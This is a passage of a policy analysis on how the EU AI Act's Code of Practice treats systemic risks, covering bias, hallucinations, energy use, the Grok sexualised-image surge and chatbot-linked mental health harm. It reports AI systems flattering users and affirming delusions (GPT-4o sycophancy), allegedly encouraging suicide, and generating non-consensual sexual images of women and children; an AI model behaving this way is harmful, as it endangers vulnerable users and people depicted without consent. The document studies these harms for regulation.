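Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. They see ChatGPT's designation under the DSA as evidence that the law can cover kinds of services that did not exist when the EU drafted it. The designation is a better example of adaptation than addictive design, but it concerns which services the law covers and does not show that anyone will find new risks in them.

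The designation may not cover the many ChatGPT conversations that involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify as one.

If it does, OpenAI would have to assess how ordinary conversations affect people's mental well-being, whether or not the risk is specific to its most advanced models, and publish the results. If it does not, the AI Act would remain the main basis for examining those conversations, and OpenAI could still argue that a harm fails the specificity test.

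## Discrimination, false outputs and environmental damage

Whether a harm passes the specificity test depends largely on how it changes as models improve. The Code mentions discrimination, false outputs and environmental damage but does not include them among its four specified risks, and the evidence supports a different conclusion about each.

The Code lists non-discrimination, false content and the environment among the examples that providers draw upon when identifying systemic risks. It also lists "discriminatory bias" and a tendency to "hallucinate" (present false information as fact) as possible sources of systemic risk. It does not list energy or water use as a source, but forecasts of energy use are among the information a provider might gather.

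Hacker and colleagues see these mentions as support for treating the harms as potentially systemic. The support is weak, because a provider can consider an example and still reject it, and a source of risk is not itself a risk. Each harm must still pass the specificity test. On the level reading, which the paper accepts as the law, a harm passes only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse than less advanced ones do.

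### Does bias grow with capability?

Researchers distinguish explicit bias, such as agreeing with a stated stereotype, from implicit bias, which appears only in a model's associations or choices. Explicit bias has mostly fallen as models have improved, but several studies found that implicit bias rose.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compares four generations of OpenAI's models in 12 test cases, using a score on which 0 means that a model treats demographic groups equally. The average score for explicit bias fell from 0.808 for GPT-3 to 0.083 for GPT-4o, while implicit bias increased over the generations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a similar pattern as models grow. At 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), explicit bias had almost disappeared (0.03), but implicit bias was about 0.72.

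The wording of a test can also change the result. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, put two kinds of question to the same models. In a simplified example, a school needs a maths teacher, and the model either says whether the school should hire Mary or has to choose between Mary and James. The prompt gives no reason to prefer either candidate. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and collected 25 answers to each prompt.

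Models that seemed almost neutral in questions about one person often showed strong preferences in questions that compared people. In one benchmark on who should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women practically alike in separate questions but picked the woman about 88% of the time in direct comparisons. The gap between the two kinds of question disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to work out the right answer.

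Marcuzzi and colleagues found that bias in these comparisons tended to increase with model size across 19 models, but there were exceptions. The largest of the ten models in their main analysis, with 120 billion parameters, picked the woman only about 55% of the time in the same benchmark.

Other results are just as mixed:

- *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) found that bias in Spanish and Catalan generally increased with model size.
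- *CoBia* (2025) found no clear correlation across five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The second largest was the safest.
- *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found no reliable link with size among models that anyone can download. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest implicit bias score, at 0.39, but the tiny Phi-4-mini scored 0.28 and the larger Mistral-7B scored 0.23. Closed models, including GPT-5-mini, showed negligible bias.
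- *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) tested six models, including Qwen3.7-Max. All six estimated that stereotypes about the target groups were more widespread than stereotypes about comparison groups, but the study could not attribute the differences between models to their size.

Most of these studies compare models by size, which is a poor substitute for the comparison the law requires. A large model from 2024 may be less capable than a small one from 2026, and both may be well behind the frontier. The evidence therefore does not show that the most advanced models are significantly more biased in each decision.

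### Wider use as a reason to include discrimination

Hacker and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed but still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. They argue that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so even subtle bias can do more damage. They find the condition on market impact easy to satisfy, since biased hiring keeps workers out of suitable jobs and biased credit scoring keeps people from borrowing.

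Suppose an older model screens 1 million job applications a year and unfairly rejects 3% of them, or 30,000. A newer model screens 10 million and unfairly rejects 2%, or 200,000. The newer model unfairly rejects a smaller share of applications but causes almost seven times as much harm.

This makes the risk specific to the newer model's capabilities if employers switched to it because it can read applications, interview candidates and rank them without supervision. If they use it because it came free with their office software, its reach caused the increase instead.

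Hacker and colleagues do not separate these causes, so their conclusion does not fully follow from the level reading. If wide use were enough to make a harm specific to a model's capabilities, almost any harm from a popular advanced model would qualify, including fake reviews that older models write just as well. The most widely used model may also not be the most advanced, because many people choose a cheaper or free one.

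The calculation itself is also open to a good objection, because without the newer model, human recruiters and older software would have screened the other 9 million applications. If they had unfairly rejected 3% of those too, there would have been 300,000 unfair rejections in total, and the newer model reduced that number by a third.

However, the number of rejections doesn't show whether the same people are rejected each time. An applicant whom one employer treats unfairly may succeed with another that uses a different method, but if all employers use the same model, it may reject the same people everywhere. Hacker and colleagues warn of such shared failures across hiring, lending and other sectors. These failures make discrimination more systemic in the ordinary sense, but an older model could also cause them if enough employers used it.

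The case for inclusion is therefore strongest for advanced agents that make decisions about people with little supervision, and much weaker for discrimination in general.

### False outputs are rarer but may be more convincing

Falling error rates seem to be a reason to exclude false outputs from the systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues cite research showing that hallucination rates fall as models get larger and with each new generation. In a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues, for example, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4.

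Even specialised products still make these errors. Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% for a legal research tool from LexisNexis and 33% for tools from Thomson Reuters, according to the same paper. *AI and digitalisation for energy* (2025), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites an October 2025 BBC study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and a May 2025 New York Times report that hallucinations were getting worse as AI became more powerful.

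These figures come from different tasks, so they do not form a trend. A model could invent fewer legal cases than its predecessor and still summarise the news badly. Only the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly measures a change between generations, and OpenAI has long since replaced both. A provider would need to run its own comparison with its current model.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that hallucinations should count as a systemic risk but that the AI Act offers only "a narrow road" to that result. Their reasoning fits the level reading well. If the most advanced models make fewer errors and each error does the same damage, the risk is lower with those models and fails the test.

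The second assumption may be wrong, because risk also depends on severity. Advanced models can write more persuasively and add sources that look correct but are misleading, so people may be more likely to act on their errors. At the rates Chelli and colleagues found, the newer model would do more harm per answer than the older one if people acted on its errors more than about 1.4 times as often (40 ÷ 29).

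Suppose an older model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, but people check its work and act on only one error in ten. They then act on a wrong answer in 1% of cases. If a newer model is wrong only 4% of the time but people act on half of its errors, the figure rises to 2%, so the harm doubles even though the error rate has fallen by more than half.

The example shows that a falling error rate is not enough to rule out the risk, but it is not evidence that people really become that much less careful. A provider could test this by giving people the same tasks with answers from an old and a new model, inserting comparable errors, and counting how often participants act on the errors. It could also study agents, which may act on their own false outputs before anyone can check them.

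Another objection to treating false outputs as a systemic risk is that other rules already cover some of them. The AI Act separately requires risk management for high-risk systems, and the DSA applies when a very large search engine uses a model to write its answers. But many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems, as Hacker and colleagues point out, so excluding false outputs from systemic risk would leave a gap.

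Even if the specificity test is met, isolated errors would not amount to a systemic risk. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues accept that even a harm this serious to one person may not be systemic if it is rare. They are more concerned about false information becoming so common that people stop trusting news, scientific work or evidence in court.

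### Is environmental damage specific to capabilities?

Hacker and colleagues conclude that environmental damage qualifies as a systemic risk under the AI Act. Larger models typically need more computing power, and therefore more electricity and water. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use more energy per query. Climate damage affects the EU market as well as the environment.

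AI's total electricity use is growing. In May 2026, a Commission spokesperson said data centres already accounted for about 3% of electricity demand, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says development of AI, cloud computing and digital infrastructures*. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their 2024 use.

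A single model's share is much smaller. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. Training a model with 10^25 operations would then take about 7 million chip-hours and 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly 0.001% of the projected figure for 2030. Training a model with a hundred times as many operations on the same chips would take about 0.1%. Answering users' queries would add to the electricity use of both models.

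These small shares are not decisive, because the definition of systemic risk refers to general-purpose models in the plural. The specificity test is the bigger problem. Under Hacker and colleagues' wording of the level reading, higher energy use seems to be enough to meet it. But the Act requires the risk to be specific to a model's capabilities, and a power station emits the same amount of carbon dioxide however capable the model it supplies is.

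The best reply is that developers often gain capability by using more computing power. This is especially clear for reasoning models, which give better answers partly by doing more computation on each one. Their capability is hard to separate from the electricity it requires.

Even so, a less advanced model may use more energy in total. Suppose a simple chatbot uses 0.3 watt-hours per answer and gives a billion answers a day, while an advanced reasoning model uses 3 watt-hours per answer but gives only 50 million. The chatbot would use 300 megawatt-hours a day and the reasoning model 150. More efficient chips and software could also reduce a model's energy use without changing what it can do.

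The condition on spread is also hard to apply to environmental damage. Demand for computing can spread through thousands of products that use the same model, but the damage comes from data centres and the power stations that supply them. Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) describes a political disagreement over whether the Act should include binding rules on efficiency and emissions or leave them to separate laws. The Commission is already preparing a law on the energy efficiency of data centres.

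The case against treating environmental damage as a systemic risk under the current definition seems stronger than the case for it. The damage still matters, but rules for data centres would probably address it more directly.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into energy data

A provider can only assess environmental damage properly if it knows how much energy its model uses. The Act separately requires providers to document this energy use. That duty also covers many less advanced models, but exempts free and open-source ones without systemic risk. A provider that does not know its model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

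The transparency chapter of the full Code of Practice is more lenient. The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes low-carbon software, says providers can claim an exemption if they lack critical information from their computing or hardware supplier. The exemption is hard to justify for the largest models. Their providers already need to know how many operations they used in training, because the 10^25 threshold is based on that number, and they can estimate the energy from it.

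*EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman in October 2025 that the exemption violated the Act. The Commission had taken the position that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*).

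Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Her encouragement does not oblige the Commission to remove the exemption. It concerns documentation and does not settle whether environmental damage is a systemic risk.

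Measurement has been a problem since the Act was negotiated. Irina Orssich, a Commission official, said in 2024 that it had been "hardly possible to measure" AI's effect on energy consumption, Kroet reported. The Commission has since consulted on how to measure it and on a possible energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

Outsiders may still find a provider's figures hard to check. In September 2026, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports complained that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*).

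### What a provider could write in its assessment

A provider could defend different conclusions for the three harms, provided that it recorded its evidence:

| Harm | Defensible conclusion | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Systemic where advanced agents select people for jobs or loans with little supervision; not shown to be systemic in other uses | Bias tests with separate questions and direct comparisons, plus data on why customers use the model |
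| False outputs | Not systemic if total harm has fallen; systemic if people or agents act on errors so often that harm has risen significantly | Error rates on realistic tasks, and a study of how often people notice the errors |
| Environmental damage | Not systemic, because the damage depends on computing and not directly on capabilities | Measured or estimated energy use for training and for answering users |

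The provider could also include all three as a precaution. That would be much easier to defend than a short statement that older models cause the same harms. For discrimination, a good score on questions about one person at a time would not be enough, because Marcuzzi and colleagues found that such questions can miss strong preferences. For false outputs, a lower error rate would not be enough without evidence of how people respond to the remaining errors.

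If a provider lacks data on how people respond, it should say so and plan a study. The Code's precautionary principle makes it hard to treat missing data as proof that the risk has not increased.

The provider should also use the same older model as the baseline for discrimination and false outputs, so that it cannot pick the comparison that makes each risk look smallest.

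## Sexualised images generated with Grok

The sexualised images that people made with xAI's chatbot Grok around New Year 2026 caused obvious harm within days, whereas discrimination, false outputs and environmental damage mostly build up slowly. Six months earlier, the Code had already named child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of risks.

Grok has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owned at the time. X had built Grok into its service in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

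### What happened

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times). Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photos or put them in sexual positions.

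In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. About 95% were replies, nearly all to another person's post. Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then asked for sexual or degrading versions.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was fixing them. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer was doing. X made its first big change on 8 January, when it limited image creation on the platform to paying users. About a week later, X said nobody could use Grok's account there to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

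Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

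In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which cites an investigation by Wired.

X had put the responsibility on users from the start. According to TechSpot, it warned in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while plaintiffs in other lawsuits argued that xAI was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

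### How many images there were

The best-known estimates come from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. AI Forensics took a separate sample but did not estimate a total.

| Who | Period covered | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in total |
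| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in total |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It applied the resulting share to the 4.4 million images that Grok had posted in nine days, a figure based on data from an analytics company.

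CCDH used a random sample and a broader definition, which included people in underwear or swimwear. It did not examine the original photos, the prompts or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its figure of 3 million is therefore not a count of non-consensual images. But both totals leave out images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

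The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Because of sampling error, the true figure could be from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly.

Bouchaud examined a sample of the same size that ended on 1 January, early in the surge, and found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal clothing.

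*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's category was sexualised images, some of which may not meet the legal definition, though even a much lower number would be very serious.

### Had anyone listed the risk beforehand?

xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter in the summer of 2025, so it had committed to draw upon the named examples when it looked for further systemic risks. It also had more specific warnings. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X. In August, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual content.

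X did not identify the risk in its published assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on the platform as a low risk. Across the reports, X treated protecting minors mainly as checking ages and controlling access to the platform, which does little for a child whose photo someone else has altered.

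X's reports do not show whether xAI considered the risk under the Code. That information would be in xAI's Model Report, which the public may never see. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would have struggled to search widely for new risks.

### Is the risk specific to advanced models?

Significant impact is the easiest of the three essential characteristics to establish. The images affected the dignity, privacy and safety of a very large number of people, including children. The impact is significant even in purely economic terms. Clubic reported that SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a securities filing.

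The risk could also spread at scale across the value chain, which includes end users, because millions of people could reach Grok through X. It also has several contributing characteristics. CCDH's estimate equals about 190 sexualised images a minute, far faster than moderators could respond. The harm was also hard to reverse. A week after X's first restrictions, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and images remained available at their direct addresses even after X removed the posts.

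Specificity is much more doubtful, because people were making such images long before Grok could. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images of real people. People make these images with many kinds of image and video models, and some of the best-known victims, such as Taylor Swift, were targeted two years before the Grok case.

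The timing of the surge also points to reach as the main cause. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and 4.4 million in the next nine, or 14 times as many. X had released the feature two days before the surge began, so a sudden improvement in the model is an unlikely explanation. The number fell sharply when X began to charge for access, although charging did not make the model less capable.

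There is a reasonable case on the other side, because Grok could edit a photo realistically in response to one plain sentence, which is itself a capability. People on the 4chan board presumably ask for help because they cannot easily make the images themselves. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said earlier tools had never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

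Only ease of use could count towards specificity, since distribution and integration concern reach. xAI could have tested ease of use by asking ordinary users to make the same harmless photo edits with Grok and with an older image model, then comparing how often they succeeded. If they succeeded almost as often with the older model, the risk would not be specific on the level reading, which requires a risk to be significantly greater with the most advanced models. That result seems likelier, because many cheap "nudification" apps already need only a photo.

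Which model edited the images could also matter. A chatbot can pass image requests to a separate model, and if that model is well behind the frontier, the specificity argument is even weaker.

xAI could therefore have considered this risk, concluded that it was not systemic and complied with the letter of the Code. The presence reading would avoid this result, because it requires only that the best models have the relevant capability, but Hacker and colleagues concluded that it is not the law.

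### How authorities responded

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X carried out and submitted a separate risk assessment before introducing Grok's features.

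More than ten months later, the case is still open. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that fine was for breaching transparency rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026).

Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X had to include it in its assessments. This argument seems right for the account that posted images directly on X, but it is harder to apply to Grok's separate app and website.

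National authorities moved faster, at least at first. Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI flooding X* describes the early steps:

- French ministers reported X to prosecutors.
- The British regulator Ofcom contacted X and xAI about their duties under the Online Safety Act.
- India's technology ministry ordered X to remove obscene material and report on its compliance.
- A Brazilian lawmaker reported the images to prosecutors and the data protection authorities.

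Data protection law is relevant because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data. But it deals with intimate deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act amendments, told Kroet that people perceived a "lacuna in the law".

### The new prohibition in the AI Act

The EU filled the gap through the Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026, which added two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on practices involving non-consensual intimate material and one on those involving child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December.

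According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), providers may not market systems intended to make such material, like nudification apps, or systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards could include filters, refusal training and ways to detect abuse. A general chatbot like Grok could fall into the second group. The prohibition also applies to people and organisations that use an AI system to make the material.

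Unlike the Code, the prohibition has no specificity test, so it applies to a small app based on an old model as well as to a leading chatbot. The maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, is more than twice the maximum for breaching the rules on general-purpose models.

However, the rule on intimate material applies only to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it leaves out partly nude images in which the intimate parts are covered. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear. The new rule would probably not cover these images, even though they contributed to the outcry that led to it. The separate rule on child sexual abuse material may cover some images of children that the rule for adults does not.

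Enforcement has only just begun. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). It is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

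### Was this the intended division of labour?

In the Grok case, a risk that the Code had already named occurred on a large scale, and the EU dealt with it through other laws. Arguably, the system worked as intended, since the Code's drafters had thought other laws better suited to some serious risks. On this view, the DSA covers what happens on X, the new prohibition covers harmful systems of any size, and the Code can be reserved for dangers that only the most advanced models pose.

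This view has a lot of merit, because a duty on a handful of leading developers would do nothing about the thousands of people who use older models to make the same images. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the DSA can reach Grok inside X but not stand-alone nudification apps. The new prohibition covers both.

The Code's enforcement was not really tested either, because the Commission had no power to enforce the rules for model providers until August 2026.

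But a division of labour works only if everyone does their part in time. The DSA required X to assess the risk before the harm occurred, but X left Grok out of its annual reports. The omission also shows a danger in Recital 118 of the AI Act, under which a platform's compliance with the DSA can count for the model's provider too. A platform's assessments can't replace the provider's own if they never mention the model.

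Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best answer when the EU has not yet enforced its existing rules. That criticism is fair for X, where the DSA already applied, but less convincing for Grok's own app and website. When people used them to make sexual images in January, the DSA case concerned Grok's functions on X, and the AI Act's new prohibition was still eleven months away. Article 55 was the EU rule best placed to make xAI examine the model itself before release, but only if the risk counted as systemic.

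## Mental health harm and emotional dependence on chatbots

Harm to mental health from long conversations with a chatbot became a prominent concern only while the drafters were finishing the Code. This makes it a fairer test of whether the procedure can identify new risks than fake sexual images. People were making those long before Grok, so the risk was already known.

The third draft, from March 2025, did not include public mental health among its examples. In late April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This is dangerous if someone is describing a delusion. The final Code named public mental health in July. The drafters updated the list while the evidence was still thin, though the timing does not prove that the GPT-4o episode prompted the addition.

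Families also began to sue AI companies over the deaths of young users. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company admitted that it had sometimes failed to block harmful content because its filter underestimated how serious the content was. More lawsuits followed in 2026:

- In June, a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).
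- In July, Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reported on a man with bipolar disorder who said the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking.
- In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

These are allegations, and a complaint gives only one side's account.

### How many people show signs of distress

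OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage, but not the number, of weekly users who show signs of three problems. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
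|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and looked for matches in real use. Detecting such conversations is difficult because they are so rare. If 50 of 100,000 users are in danger, a detector that catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 145 people. That is nearly three times the true number, and most of them would not be in danger. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and says its estimates may change materially.

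The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are already suicidal, and some of them may find the conversations helpful.

### What controlled trials found

Trials are better at separating cause from coincidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each participant to one version and to either emotional or political topics.

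The warmer versions made people more attached. Sadness at the end of conversations and interest in future AI companionship were each about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11.

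Despite this, the warmer versions had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). They did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the conversations may have been more unhelpful than harmful.

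Smaller trials also give little sign of average harm:

- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health.
- *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* found that both a therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT reduced depressive symptoms over three weeks, compared with no intervention.
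- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial with ChatGPT. As its title suggests, the support was better only for people who chose it, but it changed people's preferences either way.

These trials could easily miss the worst harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 2,028 people would include only one or two with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, far too few to tell whether a chatbot made them worse. The trials were also short, and most participants had not chosen to have an AI companion.

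### Evidence from surveys and hospital records

Studies of ordinary use last longer or cover more people, but they are worse at showing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, in two rounds. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Users chose how to use the service, so other differences between them may explain part of the link.

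The link between chatbot use and well-being seems to depend on why people use chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher well-being, while those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people. Those who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Personal use was linked to depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. The survey took place at a single point in time, so depression may have led people to use AI more.

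In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. For 17 of them, it was their first psychotic episode. In most cases the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms that were already there or just emerging, and in only three did it seem to trigger psychosis in someone previously healthy.

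The true number could be much higher, since clinicians may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. That fits the theory that the model's sycophancy caused them, but far more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues say their study design cannot establish the cause.

There is reasonable evidence that chatbots can create attachment and worsen some people's psychosis, but not that they have damaged the average user's mental health.

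### Is personal conversation a frontier capability?

The level reading requires the risk to be significantly greater with the most advanced models. None of these studies tests this, but several results suggest that the risk depends more on how a company trains its model than on how capable the model is.

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones, to produce attachment in people. Meta trained its 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which implies roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. The AI Act presumes a model to be advanced only above 10^25 operations, so a model below that threshold can make people attached to it. The five versions had much the same underlying abilities and differed mainly in warmth.

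OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. Extra training raised GPT-5's score on difficult mental health conversations from 27% to 92%, although the company had not built a new model. Clinicians also found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

A provider should not rely too heavily on that last result, because the Code generally requires providers to consider the model with few or no safeguards.

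The risk is also arguably specific to advanced models, which can remember more of a conversation, speak in a natural voice and respond more perceptively to what a person needs. The Code lists the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" as a possible source of systemic risk. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. But the increase may only reflect what companies chose to reward, since users tend to prefer friendly answers in short tests.

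The provider could settle much of this by giving an old and a new model the same warm personality, letting each person talk to one of them for several weeks, and comparing how attached people became. For delusions, simulated patients would be safer. If the two models had similar effects, the risk would fail the Code's test.

For now, specificity is unproven and the evidence leans against it, but a cautious provider would run the comparison before dropping the risk.

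### The other characteristics

The condition on market impact is easier to meet, at least on the broad reading, because the Act's definition mentions public health. In the EU, 159.1 million people use ChatGPT's search function each month. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 240,000 people. Even a small effect on a group that large could lead to many deaths.

The risk can also spread across the value chain, through a provider's own chatbot and companion apps that other companies build on its model. General-purpose chatbots seem to be the more important route. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products such as ChatGPT. Only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship.

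The six contributing characteristics give a mixed picture:

| Characteristic | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | Unproven, for the reasons above |
| Reach-dependent | Clearly fits |
| High velocity | A bad update can reach every user within days, but dependence takes weeks or months to develop |
| Compounding or cascading | Possible if people who rely on a chatbot see less of others and then rely on it more |
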